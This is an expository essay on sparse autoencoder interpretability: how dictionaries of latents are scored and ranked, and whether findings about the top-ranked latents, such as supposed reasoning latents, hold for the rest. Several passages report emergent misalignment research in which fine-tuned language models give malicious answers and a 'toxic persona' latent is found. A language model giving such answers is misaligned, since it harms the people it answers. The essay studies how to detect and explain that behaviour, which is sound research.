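# Whether sparse autoencoder findings hold beyond the top-ranked latents

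## Sparse autoencoders, latent scores and ranked lists

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, as a sum of a few units from a very large set. Researchers call these units latents and use them to look for the properties a model represents, such as a topic, a tone of voice or an inclination to give harmful advice. An SAE's full set of latents, called its dictionary, contains thousands or millions of them, so researchers studying one behaviour usually score and rank every latent, then examine a few from the top. How much those few reveal about the others depends on the score used, the length of the list, and what the researchers did with the latents they kept.

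### What the autoencoder learns

A language model turns each token of text (a word or a piece of one) into a list of numbers and updates that list layer by layer. The numbers at a given layer are the model's activations there. The obvious way to read them is one neuron at a time, and for a long while this went badly. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Their suggested explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more properties than it has neurons by giving each property its own combination of neurons, which amounts to a direction in the space of activations. An activation vector $x$ is then roughly a weighted sum of such directions:

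$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of unit $i$, $f_i(x)$ is how strongly that unit activates, and $b$ is a constant offset. There are more directions than entries in $x$, so many different sums would give the same vector. To narrow the choice, a sparse autoencoder keeps almost all the $f_i(x)$ at zero.

An SAE learns the directions and the weights together. In the notation of Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, an encoder computes the latent activations $z$ and a decoder rebuilds the original vector from them:

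$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}}) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\, z + b_{\mathrm{pre}}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is the direction of one latent. Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to make this loss small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term is the L1 penalty, which is the sum of all latent activations multiplied by a constant $\lambda$ that the researcher picks. This penalty pushes most activations to zero. Neither term includes labels for topics, tones or harmful advice, so researchers have to work out what each latent responds to after training.

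The L1 penalty increases with the size of each activation, not just with the number of active latents, so it shrinks every active latent towards zero. It also controls the number of active latents only indirectly, so $\lambda$ has to be tuned by trial and error. Gao and colleagues instead used the TopK rule: keep the $k$ largest latent activations on each token, set the rest to zero, and train on reconstruction error alone. TopK fixes the number of active latents exactly, and in their comparisons it also reconstructed activations more accurately than the ReLU version at equal sparsity. (This $k$ is unrelated to the number of latents a study later keeps from its ranked list, though papers use the same letter for both.) A more recent variant, JumpReLU, gives each latent its own threshold and sets any activation below it to zero. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), Google's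 release of SAEs for its Gemma 3 models, mainly uses JumpReLU.

McDougall and colleagues also explain that they call the learned direction a "latent" to distinguish it from the conceptual feature it may or may not represent. This distinction is worth keeping because calling a unit "the deception feature" assumes what a study should demonstrate.

### Why nobody looks at all of them

Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 latents and focused their detailed analysis on one run with 4,096. The Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries have between about 16,000 and about a million latents. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used an OpenAI dictionary with 2.1 million latents to search for the causes of malicious behaviour in GPT-4o. Gao and colleagues had already trained a dictionary with 16 million latents on GPT-4.

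At five minutes per latent, one person would need about 34 working weeks to read through a dictionary of 16,384 latents, and close to 90 years for one of 2.1 million. Language models can now do much of the reading, but running experiments on the latents still takes a lot of compute. Wang and colleagues measured misalignment on 44 prompts, and testing each of their 2.1 million latents on all of them would have required generating and grading some 92 million responses. According to the June issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), even a short transcript can yield thousands to millions of latent activations, and many of the latents involved track syntax or particular words that have no bearing on safety.

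The nominal size of a dictionary slightly overstates how many latents could reach the top of a list based on activations, because some latents never fire. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it has not activated for 10 million tokens. In their largest SAE, 7 percent of latents were dead, and in their tests without countermeasures the share reached 90 percent. A count of the latents that could have scored highly should exclude the dead ones.

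*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) still counts SAEs among the usual foundations of interpretability tools. But two publications from the company Goodfire argue that researchers can read neurons directly, without a learned dictionary. These are Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* and its technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). Researchers would still have to select which neurons to examine, since *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply to Goodfire, found that the largest Gemma 3 model needs about 286,000 neurons per token to keep its predictions almost intact.

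### From a full dictionary to ten latents

Wang and colleagues applied the usual workflow on a large scale. They studied emergent misalignment, in which a model given extra training on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code or wrong medical advice, starts to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. They ran GPT-4o on the 44 prompts before and after such training and measured how much each latent's average activation rose. They ranked the latents by this rise, averaged over nine misaligned models, and kept the top 1,000. Next, they amplified each of these in the original GPT-4o, adjusting the strength so that no more than a tenth of the answers became incoherent, and kept the ten that most strongly produced misaligned answers. They interpreted the latents only after this selection, by inspecting the documents that most activated each of the ten, partly with another model's help,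 and named one "toxic persona".

The two cuts kept ten of 2.1 million latents, or one in 210,000. The first cut scored latents by how much their activation rose, and the second by their effect on behaviour. A latent whose activation barely changed was therefore never tested for its effect on behaviour, even if that effect would have been large.

Many studies have no "before" and "after" model to compare. They use contrastive selection instead, which means scoring latents by how differently they activate on two sets of text. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, give a clear version of the recipe, which they used to test whether "reasoning" latents really track reasoning. One set consists of worked solutions and explanations, the other of general web text, with 1,000 samples from each corpus cut to 64 tokens. For each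 text they record a latent's highest activation on any token:

$$a_i(x) = \max_t f_i(x, t)$$

Taking the maximum makes a text's value less sensitive to length and repetition, but it also means that a single token can determine that value. Several methods can then reduce the two sets of values to one number per latent.

### Three contrastive scores

Cohen's $d$ is the difference between the two means divided by their pooled standard deviation:

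$$d_i = \frac{\bar{a}_i^{\mathrm{R}} - \bar{a}_i^{\mathrm{NR}}}{s_{\mathrm{pooled}}}, \qquad s_{\mathrm{pooled}}^2 = \frac{Q_{\mathrm{R}} + Q_{\mathrm{NR}}}{n_{\mathrm{R}} + n_{\mathrm{NR}} - 2}$$

R stands for reasoning text, NR for non-reasoning text, $n$ for the number of texts in a set and $Q$ for the sum of their squared deviations from the set's mean. Suppose a latent's highest activations are 0, 2, 4 and 6 on four reasoning texts, and 0, 0, 1 and 3 on four non-reasoning texts. The means are 3 and 1, and the squared deviations add up to 20 and 6. The pooled variance is therefore $26/6 \approx 4.33$ and the pooled standard deviation is about 2.08, so $d = 2/2.08 \approx 0.96$. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large, but four texts per set are far too few to trust the figure.

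ROC-AUC is the probability that a random reasoning text activates the latent more strongly than a random non-reasoning text. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none. The eight texts form 16 pairs. The reasoning text has the higher activation in 11 pairs and the lower in three, and the other two are ties at zero. The AUC is 0.69 under the formula that Ma and colleagues print, which counts ties as zero, and 0.75 under the common convention of counting each tie as half. This difference matters for SAE latents because a latent that seldom fires produces many ties at zero.

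The activation-frequency ratio ignores strength altogether and asks only how often the latent fires:

$$\mathrm{FreqRatio}_i = \frac{\mathrm{freq}_i^{\mathrm{R}} + \epsilon}{\mathrm{freq}_i^{\mathrm{NR}} + \epsilon}$$

Each frequency is the share of texts on which the latent's highest activation passes a threshold. Ma and colleagues set this threshold at half the baseline standard deviation or 0.01, whichever is larger. The constant $\epsilon = 0.01$ prevents division by zero. In the example, the threshold is about 0.71, the shares are 3/4 and 2/4, and the ratio is $0.76/0.51 \approx 1.5$.

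These scores can disagree about a single latent. If the 6 in the example were 60, the AUC and the frequency ratio would not change, but $d$ would drop to 0.75, because the one extreme text raises the standard deviation proportionally more than the mean. The frequency ratio can also be high for a latent that rarely fires on reasoning texts. A latent that fires on 2 percent of them and never on the others gets a ratio of 3, twice that of the latent in the example.

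### Steering and ablation

A high contrastive score is a correlation between a latent and a kind of text. To find out whether the latent does anything, researchers intervene on the model while it runs. Steering adds the latent's direction to the activations. Ma and colleagues write it as

$$x' = x + \gamma\, f_i^{\max}\, W_{\mathrm{dec},i}$$

where $f_i^{\max}$ is the latent's highest activation on the reasoning texts and $\gamma$ is the steering strength. At $\gamma = 1$ the push is as large as the strongest activation they observed there; a negative $\gamma$ pushes the other way. Wang and colleagues likewise add a multiple of the decoder direction, at every token.

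Ablating a latent subtracts its contribution, $z_i W_{\mathrm{dec},i}$, from the activation before the rest of the model runs. This changes nothing where the latent is inactive, whereas steering can add the direction even to text where the latent would never have fired. A strong steering effect therefore shows that the direction can produce a behaviour, while a strong ablation effect shows that the model relied on it in that particular text. Latents can be ranked by either effect, or by attribution, which uses gradients to estimate a latent's contribution to an output with less compute.

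### Two lists that are easy to confuse

Papers in this area use "top" for two orderings. The first ranks latents by score, and a study keeps the $k$ highest as its top set. The second ranks texts by how strongly they activate a single latent. The highest-ranked texts are the latent's "top activating examples", which the May issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes as the standard way to characterise a latent. Wang and colleagues used both orderings. They ranked 2.1 million latents to select ten, then looked at the documents with the highest activations for each one.

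A ranked list of latents omits the lower-ranked latents, and a ranked list of texts for one latent omits its weaker activations and the texts on which it is inactive. Gao and colleagues mention a latent that activates at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop". It scored high on an automated test with an explanation that covers every "stop", because the test gave too little weight to cases where the explanation predicts activity and there is none.

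Reading a latent's top texts is also not enough to determine what it does. The May *Circuits Updates* give the example of a model that has to name the colour of grass. Two of its units (from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE) fire on the word "green", have similar top examples and promote similar output words. Inhibiting one changes the answer from green to red, but inhibiting the other has no effect.

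Careful work on one list therefore doesn't replace work on the other. A researcher could read a thousand texts for the highest-scoring latent, from its strongest activations down to its weakest, and still know nothing about the latent at rank 5,000.

### What a ranked list leaves open

Some latents will rank at the top of a list even if none of them is related to the property under study. With 16,384 latents, some will score well by chance. A study therefore has to show that its best scores are higher than the best scores chance would produce from a dictionary of that size.

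The top-ranked latents are selected for their extreme scores. They may be easier to explain than the rest, have larger effects under steering, or reappear more reliably when researchers retrain the SAE from a different random initialization. To find out whether latents at rank 500 or rank 5,000 share these properties, researchers have to run the same tests on latents at those ranks.

The order also depends on the choice of score. With the same SAE and texts, ranking by AUC, frequency ratio or ablation effect might have put other latents at the top, and the study would then have described those.

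## What a study of the top latents can establish about the rest

Researchers can draw three conclusions about a dictionary from its top-ranked latents: that at least one latent does X (an existence claim), that most latents do X (a typicality claim), or that no latent does X (an absence claim).

A claim that some latent has a given property needs the least evidence, because one latent that passes a good test is enough. Researchers can find that latent by searching for extreme scores, provided they test it on texts they didn't use in the search. The top latents are a sensible place to look, but a hundred of them show only what is typical of the top hundred, because they were selected for differing from the rest. To claim that no latent has the property, researchers have to test every latent or explain why the ones they skipped could not have it.

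Even a claim that some latents track a property can be wrong about which property they track. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) describes a set of latents that separate good from bad reasoning, but only after a step that selects latents for doing so. The paper therefore attributes the separation to a small subset of latents, not to the whole dictionary. The subset may also be tracking something simpler than reasoning. Three structural cues (length, a closed block and a boxed answer) recover most of the separation, and a classifier that sees only words and short phrases reaches an AUC of 0.75 on held-out text.

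### The claim that reasoning latents exist

Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, make an existence claim about DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, a model trained to write out long chains of reasoning. They chose ten words that are much more common in such chains than in ordinary worked solutions, of the type "maybe", "but" and "wait". They then scored all 65,536 latents of an SAE by how much of their activation falls near those words:

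$$\mathrm{ReasonScore}_i = \frac{\mu_i^{\mathrm{near}}}{\sum_j \mu_j^{\mathrm{near}}}\, H_i^{\alpha} - \frac{\mu_i^{\mathrm{far}}}{\sum_j \mu_j^{\mathrm{far}}}$$

$\mu_i^{\mathrm{near}}$ is the latent's average activation in a window from two tokens before a reasoning word to three tokens after it, and $\mu_i^{\mathrm{far}}$ is its average everywhere else. $H_i$ ranges from 0 to 1 and is highest when the latent responds equally to all ten words. The exponent $\alpha$, set to 0.7 in the paper, controls how much that evenness counts.

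The researchers reviewed the evidence on each of the top 200 latents by hand and judged that 46 tracked uncertainty, exploration or reflection. Steering some of these 46 improved the model's results. The best one raised its score on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, from 16 to 20 (53.3 to 66.7 percent). The researchers also looked for the 46 latents in SAEs from different stages of training. None had a close match in an SAE of the base model, but 60 percent had one after the SAE was adapted to both the reasoning model and its reasoning text.

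This evidence supports the claim that some latents track reasoning. It would be weak support for any broader claim, since 154 of the 200 top-ranked latents were not selected. Galichin and colleagues say that other latents may also contribute to reasoning, but that they could not classify them confidently. The score used to rank latents is a more pressing worry, because a latent that only detects "wait" and similar words would score very highly.

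### What happened to the top 100

Ma and colleagues test latents like these against three conditions for a genuine reasoning feature. It must fire reliably on reasoning text and much less on other text. It must not fire on non-reasoning text that merely contains phrases such as "therefore". And it must still fire when the same reasoning is reworded.

Their main experiments cover three layers each of two Gemma 3 models and one layer of the DeepSeek model, for which they used the SAE from Galichin and colleagues. They paired each layer with two sets of reasoning text, hard mathematics problems (s1K) and general questions (General Inquiry), which makes 14 configurations. Three other models add six more, and two reruns with other scores bring the total to 22. In each configuration they examined the 100 latents with the highest Cohen's $d$.

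The first test was token injection. For each latent, the researchers found the tokens and short phrases that activate it most, then inserted a few into 64-token non-reasoning texts. They compared 500 texts with insertions against 500 without, tried eight ways of inserting, and kept whichever raised activation most. They called a latent "token-driven" if the rise was $d \geq 0.8$, "partially" token-driven if it was 0.5 to 0.8, and "weakly" token-driven if it was 0.2 to 0.5. If the rise was smaller or not statistically significant, they called the latent "context-dependent".

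Keeping the best of eight attempts raises the chance of a false positive, but the samples are large enough to keep that chance low. With 500 texts per group, the standard error of $d$ is about 0.06, so a latent that did not respond to the inserted tokens would reach 0.2 in at least one of eight attempts less than 1 percent of the time.

In the main configurations, between 45 and 90 percent of the top 100 latents were token-sensitive to some degree. Across all 1,400 results, 44 percent were token-driven, 12 percent partially token-driven, 18 percent weakly token-driven and 26 percent context-dependent. Latents in the additional models were less token-sensitive overall. In Llama-3.1-8B, 83 percent were token-sensitive on s1K and 67 percent on General Inquiry, but in Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-2-2B only 43 percent were on General Inquiry, slightly below the range in the paper's abstract.

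The study then used a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to search for counterexamples to the context-dependent latents. From each latent's top tokens and texts, the model proposed a pattern the latent might detect and wrote two kinds of counterexample. The first was non-reasoning text containing the pattern, which counted as a success if it activated the latent above half its highest activation on reasoning text. The second was a paraphrase of a reasoning text, which counted if the activation fell below 5 percent of that maximum. The process stopped after three successes of each kind or after ten rounds.

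One latent in Gemma-3-4B fires on arithmetic problems about sharing bananas between friends. Gemini guessed that it detects a first-person narrator announcing next steps ("I need", "I should"). The latent fired on a text about setting an alarm clock, but did not fire when Gemini rewrote the banana problem without the "I".

Ma and colleagues tested 248 context-dependent latents this way in the main configurations and judged none of them genuine. They classified 236 as confounds with high confidence. They also found no genuine case among another 117 latents from the additional models.

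A long search for failures can reject a fairly good latent. One that fired on 90 percent of paraphrases would still have a probability of about 0.89 of failing at least three times in 50 attempts. But of the 153 searches with statistics, three-quarters ended within two rounds, after at most ten paraphrases, so those latents failed on at least 30 percent of the paraphrases tried. The false positives are more debatable. Several are first-person plans, such as one that begins "First, I need to determine if the car tires are properly inflated", which a reader could fairly call reasoning.

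A small steering experiment amplified the three highest-scoring latents of one configuration. None improved the model's accuracy on AIME 2024 or on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. The abstract describes the changes as minimal, although amplifying one latent cut the GPQA score from 37.9 to 13.6 percent.

The study by Ma and colleagues is strong evidence about top-ranked latents. In their lay summary, they make a claim about what is typical, writing that shallow cues can explain "most candidate" reasoning features. The study is less direct evidence against the 46 latents from Galichin and colleagues. Both studies used the same dictionary, but Ma and colleagues selected their 100 latents with a different score and different texts, so the 100 need not include any of the 46.

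### From "none of these" to "none at all"

It is easy to read "0 of 248" and conclude that the dictionaries contain no reasoning latents. Ma and colleagues don't go that far. They limit their conclusions to the candidates and settings they studied, and they leave open that some latents mix a verbal cue with an aspect of reasoning, or that the model spreads reasoning over many latents at once. To get from their results to absence, one would have to argue as follows:

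1. If the model represents reasoning in a way that one latent could capture, the dictionary contains that latent.
2. The latent would score high enough to enter the top 100.
3. The tests would recognise it as genuine.
4. The researchers tested all 100, and none passed.
5. So the dictionary contains no reasoning latent.

The dictionary may not contain the latent at all. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes SAEs trained on artificial data with known true features. When some features occurred more often than others, JumpReLU SAEs, the main type in Gemma Scope 2, recovered only 7 to 9 percent of them, almost all from the most frequent. If SAEs trained on real models behave the same way, a model could have a direction for an uncommon reasoning step that no latent matches. The lack of a reasoning latent in the dictionary would then be weak evidence about whether the model has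 such a direction.

The tests might also reject a genuine latent. The 255 weakly token-driven latents in the main configurations never reached the counterexample stage, and a latent that tracked deduction but also activated slightly on "therefore" would be among them. This exclusion follows from the strict definition and is defensible if the aim is to certify single-purpose latents, but it is a problem for anyone trying to show that nothing in the dictionary tracks reasoning even partly.

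Ma and colleagues also did not run the counterexample test on every context-dependent latent. The main configurations had 364 in total, and when a configuration had more than 20, they tested a random sample of 20. Gemma-3-12B at layer 22 on s1K had 55. Finding no genuine latents in a sample of 20 rules out seven or more among the 55 with 95 percent confidence, but there could still be up to six.

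Ma and colleagues also offer a piece of theory that bears on absence without relying on rank. They model a reasoning activation as $h = a v_1 + b g$. The direction $v_1$ is a fixed cue, such as the presence of "wait", and $g$ is random variation spread evenly over $k-1$ other directions, standing for all the ways of wording and arranging the same reasoning. A decoder with an L1 penalty $\lambda$ keeps the cue, reduced from $a$ to $a - \lambda/2$ (or to zero if $a$ is smaller than that). The expected squared size of what it keeps from the rest is at most

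$$b^2 \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\; \frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}$$

The variation initially has an expected squared size of $b^2$. For $\lambda/b = 0.2$, the decoder keeps at most 48 percent of this when the variation spreads over 100 directions, and at most 0.3 percent when it spreads over 900. So if reasoning had no stable direction of its own, no latent at any rank would capture it. But whether it has one is disputed. If every instance of backtracking shared a direction, the decoder would keep that direction, as it does $v_1$. The paper presents the theorem as motivation for the experiments.

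### A genuine latent with a low score

The weakest step in the absence argument is the assumption that a genuine latent would score high. Suppose a latent represents one reasoning step, such as abandoning a failed approach, and fires in 5 percent of 64-token chunks of reasoning and never elsewhere. Compare it with a latent that detects a common cue word and fires in 60 percent of reasoning chunks and 20 percent of others.

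To keep the arithmetic simple, treat each latent as either on (1) or off (0). If it is on in a share $p$ of the reasoning chunks and a share $q$ of the others, and both sets are the same size, then

$$d = \frac{p - q}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\left[p(1-p) + q(1-q)\right]}}, \qquad \mathrm{AUC} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{p - q}{2}$$

Ma and colleagues considered a latent for the top 100 only if it had $d$ of at least 0.3, an AUC of at least 0.6 and a corrected $p$-value of at most 0.01. The AUC formula counts ties as half.

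| | Rare reasoning latent | Common cue latent |
|---|---|---|
| Fires in reasoning chunks | 5% | 60% |
| Fires in other chunks | 0% | 20% |
| Cohen's $d$ | 0.32 | 0.89 |
| AUC | 0.525 | 0.70 |
| $d \geq 0.3$ | passes | passes |
| AUC $\geq 0.6$ | fails | passes |

The filters drop the rare latent and keep the cue latent, even though the rare latent fires only on reasoning text and a quarter of the cue latent's activations would be false alarms if both kinds of text were equally common. The AUC filter removes the rare latent because it does not fire on 95 percent of reasoning chunks, and its zero activation there ties with its zero activation on the other text. The rare latent would easily pass the corrected significance test, since 1,000 texts per set would give 50 activations against none.

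A latent that never fires outside reasoning needs to fire in 20 percent of reasoning chunks to reach an AUC of 0.6. Dropping the filters would not help the rare latent much, since the top 100 in the main configurations have a mean $d$ between 0.675 and 1.043. Real activations also vary in strength, which lowers its $d$. If its active values had a standard deviation equal to their mean, its $d$ would drop to about 0.23 and it would fail the $d$ filter as well.

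A latent that fires in 5 percent of chunks is not especially rare. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) reports an average of 10.9 active latents per prompt in a Gemma Scope 2 dictionary of 16,384. If each token in a 64-token chunk activated that many, the chunk would activate at most about 700 different latents, or 4.3 percent of the dictionary, so the average latent would fire in at most that share of chunks. This is only a rough guide, because the 10.9 average comes from philosophical prompts at an earlier layer than those in the reasoning study.

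### The case for starting at the top

The best reply is that Ma and colleagues were not looking for the rare latent, because they require a genuine reasoning feature to activate reliably on text that involves reasoning, and the rare latent misses 95 percent of such text. A latent that met the requirement would be hard to overlook. One that fired in 90 percent of reasoning chunks and 5 percent of others, for example, would have a $d$ of about 3.2 and an AUC of 0.925, far above the average member of any top set in the study. The assumption that a latent tracking reasoning in general would rank near the top is therefore close to true by definition.

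Such a latent should also rank near the top whichever reasoning texts the researchers use. In the six Gemma 3 settings, only 11 to 32 of the top 100 latents on s1K were also in the top 100 on General Inquiry. The counterexample test again revealed only confounds among the shared latents that were context-dependent.

Testing the top-ranked latents also makes sense because they are the ones people make claims about. If the highest-scoring "reasoning" latents turn out to detect the phrase "I need to", this undermines the method that produced them, regardless of what the latent at rank 5,000 detects.

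I think this reply succeeds for general reasoning latents and leaves specific ones untouched.

The 46 latents from Galichin and colleagues are specific, in that each is supposed to track a moment of uncertainty, exploration or reflection and need not fire throughout a chain of reasoning.

A later study suggests that some dictionaries may contain single latents for specific reasoning steps. In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched whole dictionaries of 65,536 latents for the best match to each of five relations, including planning and backtracking. They fixed each choice before testing it on new passages, some rewritten to remove the verbal cues. In an SAE trained on activations averaged over spans of 32 to 512 tokens, the backtracking latent detected 66 percent of the cue-free passages. In two SAEs trained on individual tokens, like those in the reasoning study,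 the chosen latents detected under 5 percent. The 66 percent result indicates that the span-trained SAE contains at least one such latent. The token-level results agree with Ma and colleagues, but they also come from testing only the top-ranked latent for each relation.

### Whether token sensitivity changes with contrast strength

If the strongest contrasts come from cue words, latents with weaker contrasts might be less token-sensitive, and the top 100 would make the rest look more token-sensitive than they are. The published averages allow a crude check. The table gives the mean $d$ of each top set and the share of its latents that were context-dependent.

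| Model and layer | s1K: mean $d$ | s1K: context-dependent | General Inquiry: mean $d$ | General Inquiry: context-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B, 17 | 0.775 | 21% | 0.947 | 17% |
| Gemma-3-12B, 22 | 0.835 | 55% | 0.924 | 44% |
| Gemma-3-12B, 27 | 0.805 | 25% | 0.995 | 36% |
| Gemma-3-4B, 17 | 0.909 | 10% | 0.984 | 21% |
| Gemma-3-4B, 22 | 0.892 | 10% | 1.043 | 22% |
| Gemma-3-4B, 27 | 0.888 | 11% | 1.010 | 28% |
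| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, 19 | 0.675 | 23% | 0.781 | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 16 | 0.851 | 17% | 1.015 | 33% |
| Gemma-2-9B, 21 | 0.709 | 54% | 0.764 | 57% |
| Gemma-2-2B, 13 | 0.636 | 44% | 0.602 | 57% |

Across the 20 configurations, the correlation between mean $d$ and the context-dependent share is about −0.47, so top sets with weaker contrasts tend to have more context-dependent latents. But this comes almost entirely from the two Gemma 2 models, which have both low $d$ and low token sensitivity. Without their four configurations, the correlation is about −0.03. In seven of the ten model and layer pairs, both mean $d$ and the context-dependent share rise from s1K to General Inquiry. This is the opposite of the overall trend, but the change of text could explain it.

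It would help to compare latents at the top and bottom of the same list, within one configuration. The paper's additional statistics cover token concentration, the different ways of inserting tokens and the average size of the injection effect, but the paper doesn't break any of them down by rank. The experiments must have produced the necessary numbers, since every latent in a top 100 has both a contrast score and an injection score. But a trend from rank 1 to rank 100 would be weak evidence about latents near rank 5,000.

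### Sampling the tail

The direct way to learn about the untested latents is to draw some at random and test them. In a dictionary of 16,384, a study of the top 100 leaves 16,284. Suppose $K$ of these are genuine and researchers test $n$ of them. The probability that they miss every genuine one is roughly

$$\left(1 - \frac{n}{16{,}284}\right)^{K}$$

To rule out ten or more genuine latents in the tail with 95 percent confidence, a random sample must be large enough that the probability of it containing none is at most 0.05 when $K = 10$. This requires examining $n \approx 4{,}200$ latents, about a quarter of the tail, and finding no genuine ones. With the same result, ruling out 100 or more requires examining only about 480, and ruling out even one requires about 15,470, nearly the whole tail.

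These figures assume that the test detects every genuine latent. If it detects only 80 percent of them, the required sample grows from 4,200 to about 5,300. But latents that fire no more on reasoning than on other text fail the definition immediately. If half the tail were like that, researchers could exclude that half and sample about 2,100 latents from the rest.

Testing 4,200 latents in one configuration would take a manageable amount of compute, around 150 hours on one A100 GPU. This estimate uses the rates from Ma and colleagues, who needed about an hour to score a dictionary and run token injection on 100 latents, and about two more hours for the counterexamples on up to 20. It also assumes that the same share of latents, 26 percent, would go on to the counterexample stage.

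A uniform sample suits questions about the dictionary as a whole. Wang, Yang and colleagues drew 1,000 latents at random from each SAE's dictionary. They found that 34.8 percent represented a high-level concept in an SAE trained on averaged spans, compared with 17.2 percent in a standard SAE. With samples that large, each figure is accurate to within about three percentage points.

Uniform sampling is less useful for finding where a property fades, because it draws few latents from just below the top set. Of 300 drawn from the tail, about seven would come from ranks 101 to 500. Researchers can solve this by dividing the list into rank bands, drawing the same number of latents at random from each, and running the same tests on all of them, ideally without the judge knowing which band a latent came from. The table shows what they could rule out, with 95 percent confidence, if they tested 100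 latents per band and found no genuine one.

| Ranks | Latents in band | Tested | Number of genuine latents excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101–500 | 400 | 100 | 11 or more |
| 501–2,000 | 1,500 | 100 | 43 or more |
| 2,001–16,384 | 14,384 | 100 | about 420 or more |

Three hundred tests, with 100 latents per band, provide a good deal of evidence about the latents just below the top set but little about the far tail. They would also show whether token sensitivity changes with rank, though a gap of less than about 13 percentage points between bands could be sampling noise. To estimate a total for the dictionary, researchers multiply the share in each band by the band's size and add up the results.

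*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) provides a small precedent for looking below the cut-off. It replaced the lower half of a top set with random latents ranked around and just below the cut-off, and some of the mixed sets steered the model better than the original set.

Low-ranked latents also need a somewhat different test. In 1,000 chunks of text, a latent that fires in 5 percent of chunks gives 50 examples, but one that fires in 0.1 percent gives only one. Researchers would need far more text to find the rarer latent's typical tokens. Rare latents may also fail the paraphrase test because of how the SAE selects the few latents that can fire at once. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) reports that latents in TopK SAEs can look interpretable on their top examples but stop firing when the text is reworded, and that this happens mostly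 to rare latents close to the activation cut-off. Researchers could check for this effect by paraphrasing texts for equally rare latents with an uncontroversial meaning, such as a particular topic, and comparing the failure rates.

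## Testing whether top scores exceed what chance would produce

Researchers often call the highest-scoring latents outliers, which can mean either that they score far above the rest of the dictionary or that they score higher than the best latent would if none had any real link to the property. Only the second is evidence of a link, because a few noisy latents can score far above the others without being linked to anything. Many latents can also beat chance without any of them looking unusual, as would happen if half the dictionary responded to the property.

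### Standing apart from the other latents

The most informal check is to plot all the scores and look for a gap, as Ma and colleagues do for one layer of Gemma-3-12B. They give "a clearly separated region" on the right of the histogram as a reason for studying the top latents, but pure noise also leaves gaps. If 16,384 scores came from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the largest would exceed the second largest by about $0.23\sigma$ on average, which is about 1,500 times the typical distance between adjacent scores in the middle of the distribution. A histogram of such scores has a few isolated bars at each end, and narrower bins produce more of them.

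Tukey's fences replace the eye with a rule. Sort the scores, find the values a quarter and three quarters of the way up ($Q_1$ and $Q_3$), and flag anything outside

$$\left(Q_1 - 1.5\,(Q_3 - Q_1),\;\; Q_3 + 1.5\,(Q_3 - Q_1)\right)$$

*Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* (2025), a LessWrong post about emergent misalignment in Llama and Qwen models, uses these fences in its box plots. Its author fine-tuned each model on bad medical advice and ranked 131,072 latents per layer by how closely their directions matched the resulting change in activations. The author then steered with each of the top 200 and measured how far it could shift the model's answers to multiple-choice questions. Dots on the plots mark latents whose steering effect fell outside the fences. The author reasonably used the plots to help choose a layer, but a dot only means that a latent is unusual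 among 200 preselected ones.

The fences are not adjusted for the number of scores. In a normal distribution, the upper fence lies about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean, and 0.35 percent of values exceed it. A dictionary of 16,384 latents whose scores were only normally distributed noise would therefore still have about 57 high "outliers".

Skewed scores make this worse. In an exponential distribution, 4.8 percent of values lie above the upper fence, which is about 10 latents in 200 or 790 in 16,384. The steering effect in the LessWrong post is a maximum difference in probability, so it cannot be negative and probably has a longer right tail.

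When most scores are zero, the fences can fail to separate large changes from small ones. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports that only 7 to 27 percent of latents changed their activation after fine-tuning. If fewer than a quarter rise and fewer than a quarter fall, $Q_1$ and $Q_3$ are both zero, so both fences are zero and every latent that changed counts as an outlier. At 7 percent of a 16,384-latent dictionary, that would be about 1,150 outliers.

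### The best score that chance would produce

To find out what chance could produce, suppose that no latent has any link to the property. Each score is then noise around zero, roughly normal, with a standard error that depends on the number of texts. The probability that one latent lands more than $t$ standard errors above zero is at most $e^{-t^2/2}$, so among $m$ latents the expected number that do so is at most $m e^{-t^2/2}$. The highest score should lie near the point where this number falls to one:

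$$m\, e^{-t^2/2} = 1 \quad\Rightarrow\quad t = \sqrt{2 \ln m}$$

$$\text{chance maximum} \approx \text{standard error} \times \sqrt{2 \ln m}$$

Ma and colleagues use much the same argument to bound the largest of many normal variables in a proof about TopK decoding. The rule slightly overestimates the expected maximum. For 16,384 independent scores, it gives 4.4 standard errors, while the true value is close to 4.0.

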